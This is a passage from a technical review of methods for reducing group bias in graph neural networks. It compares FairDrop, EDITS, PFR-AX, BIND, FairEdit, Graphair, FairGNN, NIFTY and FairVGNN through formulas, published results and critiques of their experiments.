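| Citeseer, GAT | 42.4 | 42.6 | 42.9 |
| PubMed, GCN | 43.9 | 43.7 | 42.5 |
| PubMed, GAT | 42.3 | 43.5 | 37.4 |

The two clearest improvements, of five to six points, were with GAT. The other changes were below two points, and on Citeseer the gap did not narrow. Accuracy stayed high, at 82.4 per cent on Cora with a GCN, against 81.0 per cent without dropping. FairAdj cut the Cora gap to 32.3 points in its stronger setting, but its accuracy was only 71.8 per cent.

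A second experiment combined FairDrop with Node2Vec, which learns a representation of each node from random walks. On a Facebook graph, a neural network trained to predict gender from the representations scored 49.9 per cent, no better than chance. It scored 58.9 per cent with either of two competing fairness methods. On a graph of coauthors, the same kind of classifier identified the continent of a researcher's institution 34.4 per cent of the time, against 63.9 and 74.2 per cent for the competing methods. FairDrop's accuracy in predicting links between coauthors was 88.1 per cent, three to five points lower than that of the competing methods.

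The paper also describes two weaknesses of FairDrop. With several sensitive attributes, it alternates between them from one epoch to the next, which may not be the best solution. It treats all same-group edges alike, although some matter far more than others.

### Later tests on node classification

In 2025, Sasaki tested both rules on node classification, choosing δ between 0.1 and 0.4. The table shows results for a GCN, with training stopped at the best accuracy. Each cell gives accuracy in per cent, then ΔSP in percentage points.

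| Graph | Untreated | Undersampling | FairDrop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 78.2 / 3.8 | 78.1 / 2.2 | 78.0 / 1.4 |
| Small Pokec-z | 68.6 / 7.1 | 65.0 / 1.8 | 68.8 / 10.6 |
| Large Pokec-z | 90.1 / 6.3 | 88.0 / 4.4 | 89.1 / 9.8 |
| YAGO | 69.9 / 24.4 | 69.5 / 23.6 | 61.6 / 12.5 |
| Wikidata | 67.1 / 2.0 | 72.2 / 19.5 | 66.7 / 2.0 |

FairDrop halved the gap on YAGO but lowered accuracy by eight points, as expected when so many edges carry label information. The results also seem to have varied widely between runs. If Sasaki calculated the variances on fractions rather than percentages, as their size suggests, the gap had a standard deviation of about ten points over five runs. The improvement on Credit means little, because predicting the positive label for everyone would give an accuracy of 77.9 per cent and no gap.

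On both versions of Pokec-z, FairDrop widened the gap by more than three points. The benchmark does not establish why, but the calculation above suggests one explanation. A moderate δ leaves plenty of regional information in a graph this dense, and the model may use the full graph again at prediction.

Undersampling worked well on Pokec-z and barely changed YAGO, where the groups already had similar shares of positive labels. It greatly increased ΔSP on Wikidata, partly because the model improved. The untreated GCN did little better there than labelling everyone a politician, whereas a more accurate model reflects the real difference between men and women. Sasaki does not specify the undersampling rule, so anyone repeating the test would need to take it from the published code.

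Researchers still build on the idea of dropping same-group edges. *Fair graph representation learning* (Franco, D'Amato and colleagues, 2024) added biased edge dropout to NIFTY. *Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks* (Lu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) drops or weakens a same-group edge only if it touches a well-connected person or forms part of a triangle. Finding the triangles takes more than one pass over the edges, but the program does it only once.

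Lu and colleagues also add a penalty on the gap during training, and their tests of each component help separate the two effects. The table gives ΔSP in percentage points. NBA is a graph of 403 basketball players, and Income comes from census data.

| Graph | Penalty only | Penalty, random edges | Penalty, all same-group edges | Penalty, selected same-group edges | Selected edges, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
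| NBA | 9.20 | 7.43 | 4.44 | 2.29 | 6.54 |
| German | 1.74 | 2.12 | 1.60 | 3.12 | 4.47 |
| Credit | 1.06 | 1.18 | 0.61 | 1.48 | 8.91 |
| Income | 2.88 | 3.25 | 2.60 | 3.38 | 21.84 |
| Pokec-n | 1.42 | 1.06 | 1.19 | 1.11 | 0.57 |

Filtering the same number of edges at random gave a smaller gap than the paper's targeted choice on every graph except NBA, the smallest, although the paper credits the targeting for its results. The plain same-group rule, which is closest to FairDrop, did better than the penalty alone on all five graphs, but by less than half a point on all but NBA. On Credit and Income, nearly all of the benefit came from the penalty. However, the filter was milder than FairDrop's. It dropped at most 30 per cent of the selected edges and kept the rest at 70 to 90 per cent of their weight, whereas FairDrop with δ = 0.25 drops three quarters of same-group edges in every epoch.

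## Changing the data by optimisation before training

Some methods calculate which edges, features or training nodes contribute most to the difference between groups, then change those, rather than applying a fixed rule as FairDrop does. They need much more computation than a single pass over the edges, and several have to consider every pair of nodes.

### The distance that EDITS tries to reduce

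EDITS, which Dong and colleagues released in 2021 and presented at a conference in 2022, is designed to make the two groups' data look alike before any GNN trains on them. It measures the difference with the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average amount by which one group's values would have to move to match the other's. For groups of equal size, one can calculate this by sorting both sets of values, pairing them in order and averaging the differences. In the eight-client bank, the sorted savings scores are 3, 6, 7 and 8 in region A and 2, 3, 4 and 7 in region B. The differences are 1, 3, 3 and 1, so the distance is 2.

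The average of this distance over all features is the attribute bias. EDITS also calculates the average after the features have spread over the edges, which gives the structural bias. The spread features are

R = (β₁P + β₂P² + … + β_H P^H) X

Here X holds the rescaled features, with one row per person. P is one round of message passing in which each person's own value gets half the weight, and P² is two rounds. The weights β normally shrink with distance, so closer neighbours count for more.

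Dong and colleagues show why both measures matter with two artificial networks, each with 500 men and 500 women. In one, men and women had different features but formed edges at random, and spreading the features along the edges made the two groups more similar. In the other, the features had the same distribution in both groups, but men with high values and women with low values formed separate communities. Spreading the features made the groups less similar, so repairing the features alone would not have helped.

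Reducing the structural measure doesn't guarantee that the group becomes harder to guess, although a distance of zero would hide it completely. In the toy bank, one round of averaging reduces the Wasserstein distance between the regions from 2 to about 1.6, yet the region becomes perfectly predictable. The distance is in the units of the feature, so it doesn't reflect how the scores within each region have bunched together.

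### How EDITS edits features and edges

Minimising the exact distance is impractical, so EDITS estimates it with a one-layer neural network for each feature. The network computes a score for every person from the feature's original value and its values after each round of spreading. Training widens the gap between the groups' average scores, and a cap on the network's weights keeps the gap from growing without limit. The widest gap possible under that cap approximates the Wasserstein distance, up to a constant factor. The sum of these gaps over all features is D below.

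In each epoch, EDITS updates these networks, then the features, then the edges. The feature update multiplies every column of X by its own weight θ, between 0 and 1, and takes a step towards minimising

D + μ₁‖X̃ − X‖² + μ₂‖θ‖₁

where X̃ is the reweighted version. The middle term is the sum of all squared changes to the features, which keeps them close to the originals. The last term adds up the weights and so pushes unneeded ones towards zero.

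The edge update has the same form. It starts from the original adjacency matrix A, whose entries are 1 for pairs with an edge and 0 for all others, and adjusts a copy Ã to reduce

D + μ₃‖Ã − A‖² + μ₄‖Ã‖₁

The entries of Ã can take any value between 0 and 1 during training. After each step, EDITS averages the two entries for each pair of people so that the matrix stays symmetric.

When training ends, EDITS removes the features with the smallest weights and converts the fractional edge weights back to 0 or 1. Suppose the largest increase in any entry is 0.4, the largest decrease is 0.6 and the user sets the threshold r to 0.5. EDITS adds every missing edge whose weight rose by more than 0.2 and deletes every edge whose weight fell by more than 0.3. All other entries return to their original values. The cut-offs depend on the largest changes, so r does not fix the number of edits in advance.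 If r is below 1, the entry that changed most flips, however small the change.

EDITS needs a dense matrix because it can only test whether adding a missing edge would bring the groups closer by calculating a gradient for that pair of nodes, and the published algorithm does this for every pair. The μ₄ term sets many entries to zero, but this saves no memory because any of them can become nonzero again at the next step. EDITS ran out of memory when Merchant and Castillo tried it on the large Pokec-z graph.

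### What EDITS achieved on small graphs

The original experiments used six real graphs, none with more than 30,000 nodes. UCSD34 is a Facebook network from a Californian university, with gender as the sensitive attribute and a student's major as the label. The table gives results for a GCN, with AUC and ΔSP multiplied by 100.

| Graph | Nodes | Fall in structural bias | AUC | ΔSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
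| German | 1,000 | 66% | 74.5 → 71.0 | 43.1 → 2.0 |
| UCSD34 | 4,132 | 7% | 63.3 → 62.4 | 1.3 → 0.3 |
| Small Pokec-n | 6,185 | 14% | 63.2 → 61.8 | 3.4 → 0.9 |
| Small Pokec-z | 7,659 | 10% | 67.8 → 67.4 | 5.7 → 2.7 |
| Recidivism | 18,876 | 53% | 86.9 → 86.0 | 7.9 → 5.4 |
| Credit | 30,000 | 47% | 73.6 → 70.2 | 12.9 → 9.1 |

Dong and colleagues also trained GraphSAGE and GIN on the repaired graphs. ΔSP and ΔEO both fell in all 18 combinations of graph and backbone. AUC fell in 13 of them, by at most 3.5 points.

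The fall in the structural measure was a poor predictor of how much ΔSP improved. On small Pokec-z, the measure fell by only 10 per cent while ΔSP halved, but on Credit the measure fell by 47 per cent and ΔSP by only 29 per cent. Anyone tuning EDITS by its own bias measures, as the paper does, should also check the gap in a trained model's predictions.

The most dramatic result, on German, also needs careful interpretation. The German data contain 700 good risks among 1,000 clients, so a model that classified everyone as a good risk would have no gap and an F1 score of 82.4. (F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of positive cases found.) The GCN trained on the repaired graph had the same F1 score and a gap of two points, so it may have classified almost everyone as a good risk. Its scores still ranked clients better than chance (AUC 71), and a different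 cut-off might have made more use of them.

On German, Credit and the two artificial networks, editing only the edges reduced structural bias more than editing only the features. EDITS can also handle more than two groups by adding up the squared estimates for every pair. On an artificial network with three groups, this cut both measures by about half or more for every pair, and AUC stayed at 67.1.

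EDITS has since become a common baseline, but Sasaki left it out of the 2025 benchmark on the grounds that FairSIN had already outperformed it.

### PFR-AX: new coordinates, then new edges

PFR-AX, proposed by Merchant and Castillo in 2023, builds on PFR (pairwise fair representations), a 2020 method by Lahoti and colleagues for tabular data. PFR gives each person new features so that people who should count as equals have similar features even if they belong to different groups.

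PFR first builds two similarity graphs, separate from the original network. The first joins each person to the k people with the most similar features, leaving out the sensitive attribute. Its weights, W^X, are close to 1 for people with nearly identical features and shrink as their features diverge. For the second graph, PFR ranks people within each group on a chosen variable, divides each ranking into equal-sized quantiles, and joins people from different groups who fall in the same quantile. These links form the matrix W^F.

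In the eight-client bank, A1 and A3 are in the top half of region A by savings, and B2 and B4 are in the top half of region B. PFR links both of these A clients to both of these B clients, and links the bottom halves in the same way. It therefore treats A3, with a score of 7, as equal to B4, with a score of 4. That makes sense if the regional difference in savings reflects past disadvantage and does not help predict who will repay, but in this bank A3 would repay and B4 would not.

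The choice of ranking variable therefore matters. Lahoti and colleagues used risk scores from a commercial supplier. Merchant and Castillo, who had no such scores, used the loan amount for the German dataset, the largest recent bill for Credit and spoken language for Pokec-z. It is hard to see why two people in the same quantile for language should count as equally deserving.

PFR then finds new coordinates x̃ that minimise

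(1 − α) Σ W^X_uv ‖x̃_u − x̃_v‖² + α Σ W^F_uv ‖x̃_u − x̃_v‖², subject to X̃ᵀX̃ = I

where both sums run over all pairs of people u and v. Each link acts like a spring that pulls two people together, and α sets the strength of the links between groups. Without the constraint, the best solution would be to give everyone the same coordinates. The constraint prevents this by requiring the new features to have a fixed size and to be uncorrelated in the sense of having zero dot products with each other.

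Let W = (1 − α)W^X + αW^F, and let L be its Laplacian, a matrix with each person's total link weight on the diagonal and −W_uv elsewhere. The objective then equals 2 tr(X̃ᵀLX̃), where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. An eigendecomposition of L minimises this under the constraint. The columns of X̃, which are the new features, are the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues.

Merchant and Castillo report that the computation required for this step grows in proportion to n³. The faster iterative approach mentioned earlier depends on W being sparse, but the links between groups can make it less sparse. With a fixed number of quantiles q and groups of n₀ and n₁ people, W^F contains about n₀ × n₁ / q links. Two groups of 30,000 people would have about 90 million links with ten quantiles and 900,000 with 1,000 quantiles.

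To repair the edges, PFR-AX first runs DeepWalk, which uses random walks to place each person in a 128-dimensional space where closely connected people are near each other. It then applies PFR to these positions, using another eigendecomposition, and builds a new graph.

1. Start with no edges and note how many neighbours each person had in the original graph.
2. For each person u with δ original neighbours, find the δ closest people in the new space.
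3. Join u to one of them, v, only if u is also among v's closest people.
4. Stop adding edges to anyone who has regained their original number, and stop altogether once the graph has as many edges as before or after a fixed number of rounds.

This roughly preserves how many connections each person has, but not whom they are connected to. EDITS leaves most edges as they were, whereas PFR-AX creates all of them afresh, so an edge in a bank's network would no longer mean that two clients had sent each other money.

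The original tests of PFR-AX used German, Credit, Penn94 (about 41,000 nodes) and the large Pokec-z graph (about 67,000), which included larger graphs than the EDITS tests. On German, PFR-AX lowered ΔSP by up to 70 per cent while AUC fell by less than 5 per cent, and it also gave good trade-offs on Credit. On Penn94 and Pokec-z, changing only the features or only the edges worked better than changing both. Deleting the sensitive column did particularly well on Pokec-z, so it was hard to justify the much slower repair there, in which PFR alone took 47 minutes.

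### BIND: finding the most harmful training nodes

BIND deletes nodes that represent people from the training data. *Interpreting Unfairness in Graph Neural Networks via Training Node Attribution* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduces it as a way to estimate how much each training node contributes to a model's bias. Measuring this directly would require deleting each node in turn, retraining the GNN and measuring the bias each time. BIND trains the model once and estimates how deleting each node would change the bias.

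Deleting one person rarely changes anyone's yes-or-no prediction, so ΔSP would usually stay the same. BIND therefore uses Γ, the Wasserstein distance between the two groups' predicted probabilities, which reflects small shifts. A second version of Γ includes only people whose true label is positive, to match ΔEO.

The estimate relies on the fact that training ends near a minimum of the loss. Removing person i takes away that person's own loss and also changes the losses of nearby training nodes, which no longer receive messages from i. Let gᵢ be the gradient of this combined change. The weights w then move to a new minimum nearby, and the bias changes by approximately

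ΔΓᵢ ≈ (1/m) (∂Γ/∂w)ᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

where m is the number of training nodes. H, the Hessian, contains the second derivatives of the loss and describes how sharply it curves. If the curve is steep, the weights move only a little.

For example, take a model with a single weight, 100 training nodes and a curvature of 2. If gᵢ is 4, deleting person i moves the weight by (1/100) × 4/2 = 0.02. If Γ falls by 0.5 for each unit increase in the weight, the deletion lowers the bias by about 0.01. BIND makes this estimate for every training node and deletes the most harmful ones. (The paper has a minus sign in its version of the last step, which conflicts with its own definitions. Anyone writing new code should retrain without a few of the nodes to check the sign.)

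In the original tests, the estimates had a correlation above 0.9 with the results of retraining on all four graphs, and calculating them was more than 450 times faster than retraining for each node. The table shows the results after Dong and colleagues deleted 1 or 10 per cent of the training nodes and trained a GCN on the rest, with EDITS for comparison. Each cell gives accuracy in per cent, then ΔSP in percentage points. The Income graph links people with similar census records, and its sensitive attribute is race.

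| Graph | Nodes | Untreated | BIND, 1% | BIND, 10% | EDITS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 14,821 | 74.7 / 25.9 | 75.2 / 19.2 | 71.7 / 14.7 | 68.3 / 24.0 |
| Recidivism | 18,876 | 89.8 / 7.5 | 88.7 / 7.4 | 88.5 / 6.6 | 89.6 / 5.0 |
| Small Pokec-z | 7,659 | 63.2 / 7.3 | 63.5 / 6.8 | 62.9 / 1.0 | 61.6 / 1.3 |
| Small Pokec-n | 6,185 | 58.5 / 6.6 | 60.6 / 5.9 | 58.8 / 2.5 | 56.8 / 2.8 |

The training sets had at most 500 nodes per class, so 1 per cent is at most ten people. On Income, removing about that many lowered ΔSP by nearly seven points without reducing accuracy. However, the paper defines Γ on the test set, and the version that matches ΔEO also uses the test labels. If the experiments followed that definition, BIND chose its deletions using the same test set on which the paper then measured the improvement. Choosing the deletions with validation data instead would make the test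 fair.

BIND is faster than retraining but still slow. For each training node, it must calculate how the loss of every nearby training node would change. Its running time is proportional to m × r × t, where m is the number of training nodes, r is the average number of training nodes within reach of another, and t is the number of weights. In a dense graph, or with more layers, r can approach m, and the time then grows with the square of the training set's size. Recidivism has about 11,300 training nodes if 60 per cent of its people are used for training. That is 11 times the maximum in the original experiments and could take up to 128 times the work.

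The formula also leaves out the time needed to run the GNN, which grows with the size of the whole graph. This may explain why BIND finished within Sasaki's 24-hour limit on the small version of Pokec-z but not on the large one, even though the large one has no more labelled people.

### FairEdit and Graphair: a model does the editing

BIND needs a trained model to choose what to delete. FairEdit and Graphair edit the graph while a model trains, which makes them less clearly distinct from in-processing methods.

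Loveland, Pan and colleagues (2022) propose adding edges as well as deleting them in *FairEdit*, reasoning that discrimination can leave a graph without edges that would otherwise exist. Their simplest method tries every possible addition or deletion during a training epoch and keeps the one that most improves counterfactual fairness, the share of predictions that stay the same when a person's sensitive attribute changes. This requires testing 999,000 candidates for each edit on the 1,000-node German graph, and the method was too slow to run on the Credit graph.

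FairEdit itself uses gradients instead of the full search. It proposes a random set of new edges between groups and deletions within groups, then runs the model on the original and altered graphs. It makes the edit with the largest gradient, meaning the one that most affects the difference between the two sets of predictions. This is only a rough guide, because the rule ignores the gradient's sign, so an influential edit can also make the gap worse. The edge scores can take memory proportional to n², although according to the paper FairEdit should need much less when it proposes few additions.

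Loveland and colleagues tested FairEdit with three backbones on German, Recidivism and Credit, which have between 1,000 and 30,000 nodes. ΔSP fell in six of the nine cases, by at most 2.1 points, and rose in the other three, including from 24.1 to 34.3 points on German with APPNP. The paper's search method makes only about ten edits per run, and FairEdit's algorithm has the same limit. So few edits hardly change homophily on graphs with hundreds of thousands of edges, and ordinary variation between training runs could explain many of the differences.

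*k-hop Fairness* (2026) applies a greedy approach similar to *FairEdit*'s to link prediction. It repeatedly adds the missing edge that, according to the gradient, would most reduce structural bias at a chosen distance, such as among neighbours of neighbours. Reducing bias at one distance also changed it at others, so anyone editing a graph this way should measure bias at several distances.

Graphair learns how to edit a graph instead of following a fixed rule. Ling, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Fair Graph Representations via Automated Data Augmentations*, use a GNN to predict the probability of an edge between every two people and the probability of keeping each feature value. The program draws a new graph from these probabilities, and three further components judge it:

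- An adversary tries to guess each person's group from the new graph, and the editing model learns to make it fail.
- A contrastive loss rewards similar representations of the same person in the old and new graphs.
- A reconstruction loss penalises large departures from the original edges and features.

An adversary on its own is not enough because, as Ling and colleagues point out, the editing model could defeat it by connecting every pair of nodes and setting all features to zero, which would hide the group but also everything else. The other losses prevent this but add computation. The reconstruction loss covers every pair of nodes, and the contrastive loss compares each node with all the others, so training on a large graph needs a great deal of memory or some form of sampling.

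Graphair's output also differs from that of EDITS, because Graphair trains an encoder together with the editor and passes the encoder's representations to a classifier. The fairness correction therefore lies partly in a model. *Reproducibility Study Of Learning Fair Graph Representations Via Automated Data Augmentations* (2024) repeated the node classification experiments on graphs of 403 to 67,797 nodes and could only partly reproduce the main performance claim. On Pokec, the results were fairer but less accurate. Switching off feature masking raised accuracy, which suggests that the masking had removed useful information.

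Researchers continue to combine the two approaches. *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Counterfactual Debiasing* (2025) first alters the graph so that people's neighbours in it are more mixed, then trains the classifier against an adversary.

### Can one repair serve every later model?

The main argument for repairing data is that it only has to be done once. A bank could repair its client network and let several teams train any models they like, without adding a fairness method to each one. Dong and colleagues set up the EDITS code this way, with one program that saves the repaired data and another that trains a model on them.

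The evidence for reusing repaired data is good when only the backbone changes. EDITS narrowed the gap with all three backbones on all six graphs, although it chose its edits without using any of those backbones. Reuse can also save time. In Merchant and Castillo's tests on large Pokec-z, PFR took 47 minutes, while rebuilding the edges and training a GNN each took less than five minutes. NIFTY, which corrects the model during training, took about 22 minutes. At those speeds, repairing the data once and reusing it takes less total time than NIFTY by the fourth model, unless the repair has to be rerun with different settings.

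The case is weaker when the task changes. EDITS never uses the labels, so it would make the same edits whether the bank wanted to predict loan repayment or interest in a new savings account. A feature that differs between groups adds to the distance whether or not it helps with the task. In the toy bank, the savings score is the only feature and predicts repayment perfectly. Setting its weight to zero would remove the distance between the regions but leave the bank with no way to tell its clients apart. The terms that keep the data close to the original limit such damage, but they apply equally to useful and useless features.

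Even a perfect repair would reduce accuracy more on some tasks than on others. If the data contained no information about the group, any model trained on them would approve both groups at about the same rate. When the groups' true rates differ, some of those decisions must be wrong. The minimum error rate is the smaller group's share of the population multiplied by the difference between the true rates. In the toy bank, that is ½ × ½, or two of the eight decisions. By Sasaki's counts, it would be about 10 per cent for predicting politicians in Wikidata, where the rates for men and women differ greatly, but only 0.4 per cent for the label in YAGO. ΔEO could still be large in either case, because equal approval rates overall do not ensure equal approval rates among qualified people.

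The loss of accuracy is serious in some experiments but small in others. In the BIND comparison, EDITS lowered accuracy by less than two points on three graphs. On Income, it lowered accuracy by more than six points and reduced ΔSP by only two. Using BIND to delete 1 per cent of the training nodes in Income gave a smaller ΔSP and better accuracy than EDITS, probably because BIND uses the labels and a trained model. Merchant and Castillo likewise found that EDITS greatly reduced accuracy for fairly small improvements in ΔSP.

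Using the task to guide the repair avoids some of this damage but makes the result less reusable. BIND's list of harmful nodes depends on one model and one label, and Dong and colleagues did not test whether a list calculated for one backbone helps another. PFR-AX needs no labels, but its ranking variable should suit the decision. Loan size, for example, might be reasonable for credit risk but irrelevant to fraud. The claim that one repair can serve any task remains untested, because none of the original experiments used one repaired graph to predict two different labels.

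EDITS and PFR-AX also do not fully repair the data of clients who join later. The feature weights from EDITS apply to new clients, because they multiply each column by a fixed number. But EDITS repairs edges only between people already in the graph, so a new client's edges are unrepaired. PFR-AX, as Merchant and Castillo formulate it, calculates coordinates for existing people and has no formula for new ones. A bank whose network changes every day would have to repeat the repair regularly or accept that its model makes predictions on data that differ from its training data.

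## Training with a fairness penalty or an adversary

Most in-processing methods put the correction into the model's weights, so the bank doesn't have to repeat a repair whenever clients join. But they add work to every training run, and training can fail in ways the fairness measures don't detect.

### Penalising the gap

The simplest in-processing method adds one term to the loss:

L = L_task + λ × gap

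L_task is the ordinary prediction loss, and the weight λ sets how much accuracy the model should give up for a smaller gap. ΔSP itself can't serve as the gap, because it counts yes-or-no decisions. If training raises a client's predicted probability of repaying from 0.40 to 0.45, the client stays below a cut-off of 0.5 and ΔSP doesn't change. Its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so it gives training no direction. A smooth stand-in uses the probabilities instead:

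gap = | mean probability in group 0 − mean probability in group 1 |

With four clients in a group, the same change moves the mean by 0.0125. A stand-in for ΔEO averages only over people whose true label is positive.

Another common penalty is the absolute covariance between group and prediction. It equals the gap in means multiplied by π(1 − π), where π is the share of people in group 1. That factor is 0.25 for groups of equal size but about 0.08 on Credit, where the smaller age group makes up 9 per cent. The same λ therefore penalises the gap about a third as strongly on Credit as on a graph with equal groups, so a λ that worked on one graph may have little effect on another.

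The effect of λ is easy to calculate for a model that can tell the toy bank's two regions apart but not the clients within each region. Three quarters of the A clients and one quarter of the B clients would repay.

| λ | Probability for A | Probability for B | Smooth gap | ΔSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 1 |
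| 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 0.5 or more | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

The smooth gap shrinks steadily, but the bank approves all of region A and nobody in region B until λ reaches 0.5, when everyone has the same score. In a real model, scores vary within each group, so ΔSP usually falls more gradually. The smooth gap can also reach zero while ΔSP is still large. If all four A clients score 0.51 and the B clients score 0.99, 0.35, 0.35 and 0.35, both means are 0.51 but ΔSP is 0.75. Anyone training with a penalty should also track ΔSP on validation data.

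A penalty on the parity gap needs no labels, so it can cover every person whose group is known. It stores one number per person and adds no network. The group means must cover many people, since a mean over a small batch is noisy. In the component tests by Lu and colleagues described earlier, a penalty alone left a ΔSP of between 1 and 3 points on four of five graphs, a baseline that more elaborate methods ought to beat.

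### FairGNN: guessing the missing groups

Many people don't disclose their group. Dai and Wang (2021), in *Say No to the Discrimination*, designed FairGNN for that situation. On the large Pokec graphs they trained it with the labels of 500 users and the regions of only 200. It has three parts:

- The estimator, a GCN, learns from the known groups and fills in everyone else's.
- The classifier, which can be any GNN of the usual kind, produces a representation h of each person and predicts the label from it.
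- The adversary, a linear classifier, guesses the estimated group from h.

The full objective is

min over classifier and estimator, max over adversary: L_C + L_E + α |Cov(ŝ, ŷ)| − β L_A

where ŝ is the known or estimated group and ŷ the predicted probability. L_C, L_E and L_A are the prediction errors of the classifier, the estimator and the adversary. The adversary's weights maximise the expression, which means making L_A small. The classifier's weights minimise it, which means predicting labels well while making L_A large. (The paper first defines L_A with the opposite sign. Anyone writing new code should check that the adversary gets better when the classifier is frozen.)

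Training starts with the estimator alone, then updates all three parts together. As written, the objective also rewards the estimator for vaguer guesses, because they lower the covariance. Only L_E counteracts this.

The estimator uses the same homophily that causes the problem. Dai and Wang found that 95 to 96 per cent of the edges in the large Pokec graphs join users from the same region, which confirms the figure from Jiang and colleagues. On Pokec-z, their estimator reached an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.69 for a network that ignored the edges.

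The method can work even if the estimator assigns some people to the wrong group. Suppose 80 per cent of the people it puts in group 1 are really in group 1, and so are 30 per cent of those it puts in group 0. Let p₁ and p₀ be the distributions of h in the true groups. If h has the same distribution in both estimated groups, then 0.8p₁ + 0.2p₀ = 0.3p₁ + 0.7p₀, so p₁ = p₀ and h also has the same distribution in both true groups. This argument assumes that the estimator's mistakes are independent of h given the true group. Dai and Wang consider this generally true because the two networks share no weights, but both use the same graph. Someone from region A whose friends all live in region B is likely to get both a wrong guess and an unusual representation, which breaks the assumption for the people with the most connections to the other group.

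The results were strong all the same. Each cell gives accuracy in per cent, then ΔSP in percentage points, averaged over five runs.

| Graph | No edges | GCN | FairGNN with GCN | GAT | FairGNN with GAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large Pokec-z | 65.3 / 3.8 | 70.2 / 9.9 | 70.0 / 0.9 | 70.4 / 9.1 | 70.1 / 0.5 |
| Large Pokec-n | 63.1 / 3.3 | 70.5 / 9.6 | 70.1 / 0.8 | 70.3 / 9.4 | 70.0 / 0.6 |
| NBA | 63.6 / 6.0 | 71.2 / 7.9 | 71.1 / 1.0 | 71.9 / 10.2 | 71.5 / 0.7 |

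On Pokec, using the edges raised accuracy by five to seven points but more than doubled the fairness gap. FairGNN kept nearly all of the accuracy and had a smaller gap than the model without edges. On Pokec-z, the adversary and the covariance term each narrowed the gap alone, but worked better together. Without the estimator that predicts users' missing regions, the gap was much larger, because the 200 users whose regions were known were too few to train against.

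### NIFTY: flipping the sensitive attribute

NIFTY, introduced in *Towards a Unified Framework for Fair and Stable Graph Representation Learning* (Agarwal, Lakkaraju and Zitnik, 2021), is designed for counterfactual fairness and uses no adversary. It trains the model to give a person nearly the same representation when only the sensitive attribute changes.

In each epoch the program makes altered copies of the graph. It flips the sensitive attribute, adds random noise to about a tenth of the other feature values and drops about one edge in a thousand. The loss is

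(1 − λ) L_C + λ L_S

where L_S measures the angle between a person's original and altered representations, after a small extra layer has transformed one of them. The comparison runs in both directions, and each time the program treats the untransformed representation as fixed. The original experiments used λ = 0.6.

In each layer, NIFTY also divides the weight matrix applied to a person's own representation by its largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. This keeps the effect of a flipped attribute from growing from layer to layer, but the proof covers only the path through the person's own features. It doesn't cover changes in the messages from neighbours, which occur because, according to the survey *Fairness in Graph Mining* (2022), NIFTY flips every node's attribute at once.

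Agarwal and colleagues report the flip rate, the percentage of test nodes whose predicted label changes when their attribute flips. It fell in all 15 combinations of three graphs and five backbones, and ΔSP fell in 13. The table shows some of the results.

| Graph and backbone | Flip rate | ΔSP | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| German, GCN | 21.4 → 1.1 | 41.9 → 15.1 | 74.0 → 70.3 |
| Recidivism, GCN | 9.0 → 0.8 | 8.5 → 3.2 | 86.5 → 81.4 |
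| Recidivism, GraphSAGE | 6.4 → 0.5 | 1.8 → 6.4 | 91.3 → 92.4 |
| Credit, GCN | 2.0 → 0.6 | 10.8 → 12.4 | 73.0 → 71.9 |
| Credit, GIN | 14.9 → 0.6 | 13.5 → 4.9 | 73.7 → 71.3 |

The two exceptions show how a model can pass the flip test while the gap between groups grows. Flipping the sensitive column doesn't change the correlated features or the edges. In the toy bank, region isn't a feature at all, so the flipped copy would be identical to the original and NIFTY wouldn't detect even a ΔSP of 1. Deleting the sensitive column is enough to make the flip rate exactly zero, but the original experiments didn't include that baseline.

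Most of the lost accuracy seems to come from the normalised weights. On Recidivism with a GCN, the weights alone lowered AUC from 86.5 to 80.0 and ΔSP from 8.5 to 5.9. The similarity term alone gave an AUC of 84.8 and a ΔSP of 4.3, both better than with the weights alone.

Later methods try to change more than the attribute itself. *Counterfactual Learning on Graphs* (2023) describes GEAR, which trains an additional generative model of each person's neighbourhood so that information causally related to the attribute changes along with it. The quality of the resulting copies is limited by how well that model captures the dependencies between variables.

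### FairVGNN: learning which features to hide

A method can look directly for features that correlate with the sensitive attribute. In *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Mitigating Sensitive Attribute Leakage*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) first masked the four most correlated features, including the sensitive attribute itself, and trained a GCN on the rest. On German, ΔSP fell from 35.2 to 11.4. It fell to 8.3 when they instead ranked the features by their correlation after propagating them along the graph's edges. On Credit, both rankings gave the same result, and ΔSP only fell from 12.9 to 12.0.

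FairVGNN instead learns the mask, as a probability for each feature that it stays visible. Every epoch it draws K masks, each hiding the same features for everybody, and runs the GNN on the data under each mask. The choice to hide or show a feature has no useful gradient, so training uses a smooth approximation here as well. A discriminator predicts each person's group from the representations, and training adjusts the mask probabilities to move its output towards 0.5. A further term discourages hiding too much.

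The method then limits each of the GNN's first-layer weights according to how often the masks keep the corresponding feature. If the base limit is 0.1, no weight may exceed 0.09 for a feature kept 90 per cent of the time, or 0.02 for a feature kept 20 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues added this step because adversarial training is unstable and the masked features may still reveal the group.

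They tuned the older methods separately for each graph and compared them using a GCN. Each cell again gives accuracy, then ΔSP.

| Graph | Untreated | NIFTY | FairGNN | FairVGNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 73.4 / 35.2 | 69.9 / 5.7 | 69.7 / 3.5 | 70.2 / 1.7 |
| Credit | 73.7 / 12.9 | 73.5 / 11.7 | 73.4 / 12.6 | 78.0 / 5.0 |
| Recidivism | 84.6 / 7.4 | 74.2 / 2.4 | 82.9 / 6.9 | 84.7 / 6.5 |

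FairGNN did far less here on Credit and Recidivism than it had done on Pokec.

### What the extra parts cost

Most of the added computation comes from running a GNN several times per training step. The linear adversary in FairGNN has only about one weight per entry in the representation.

| Method | GNN passes per step | Sets of activations stored | Added parts | Needs many people at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
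| Penalty | 1 | 1 | none | group means |
| FairGNN | 2 | 2 | estimator GNN, adversary | covariance |
| NIFTY | 3 | up to 3 | one small layer | nothing further |
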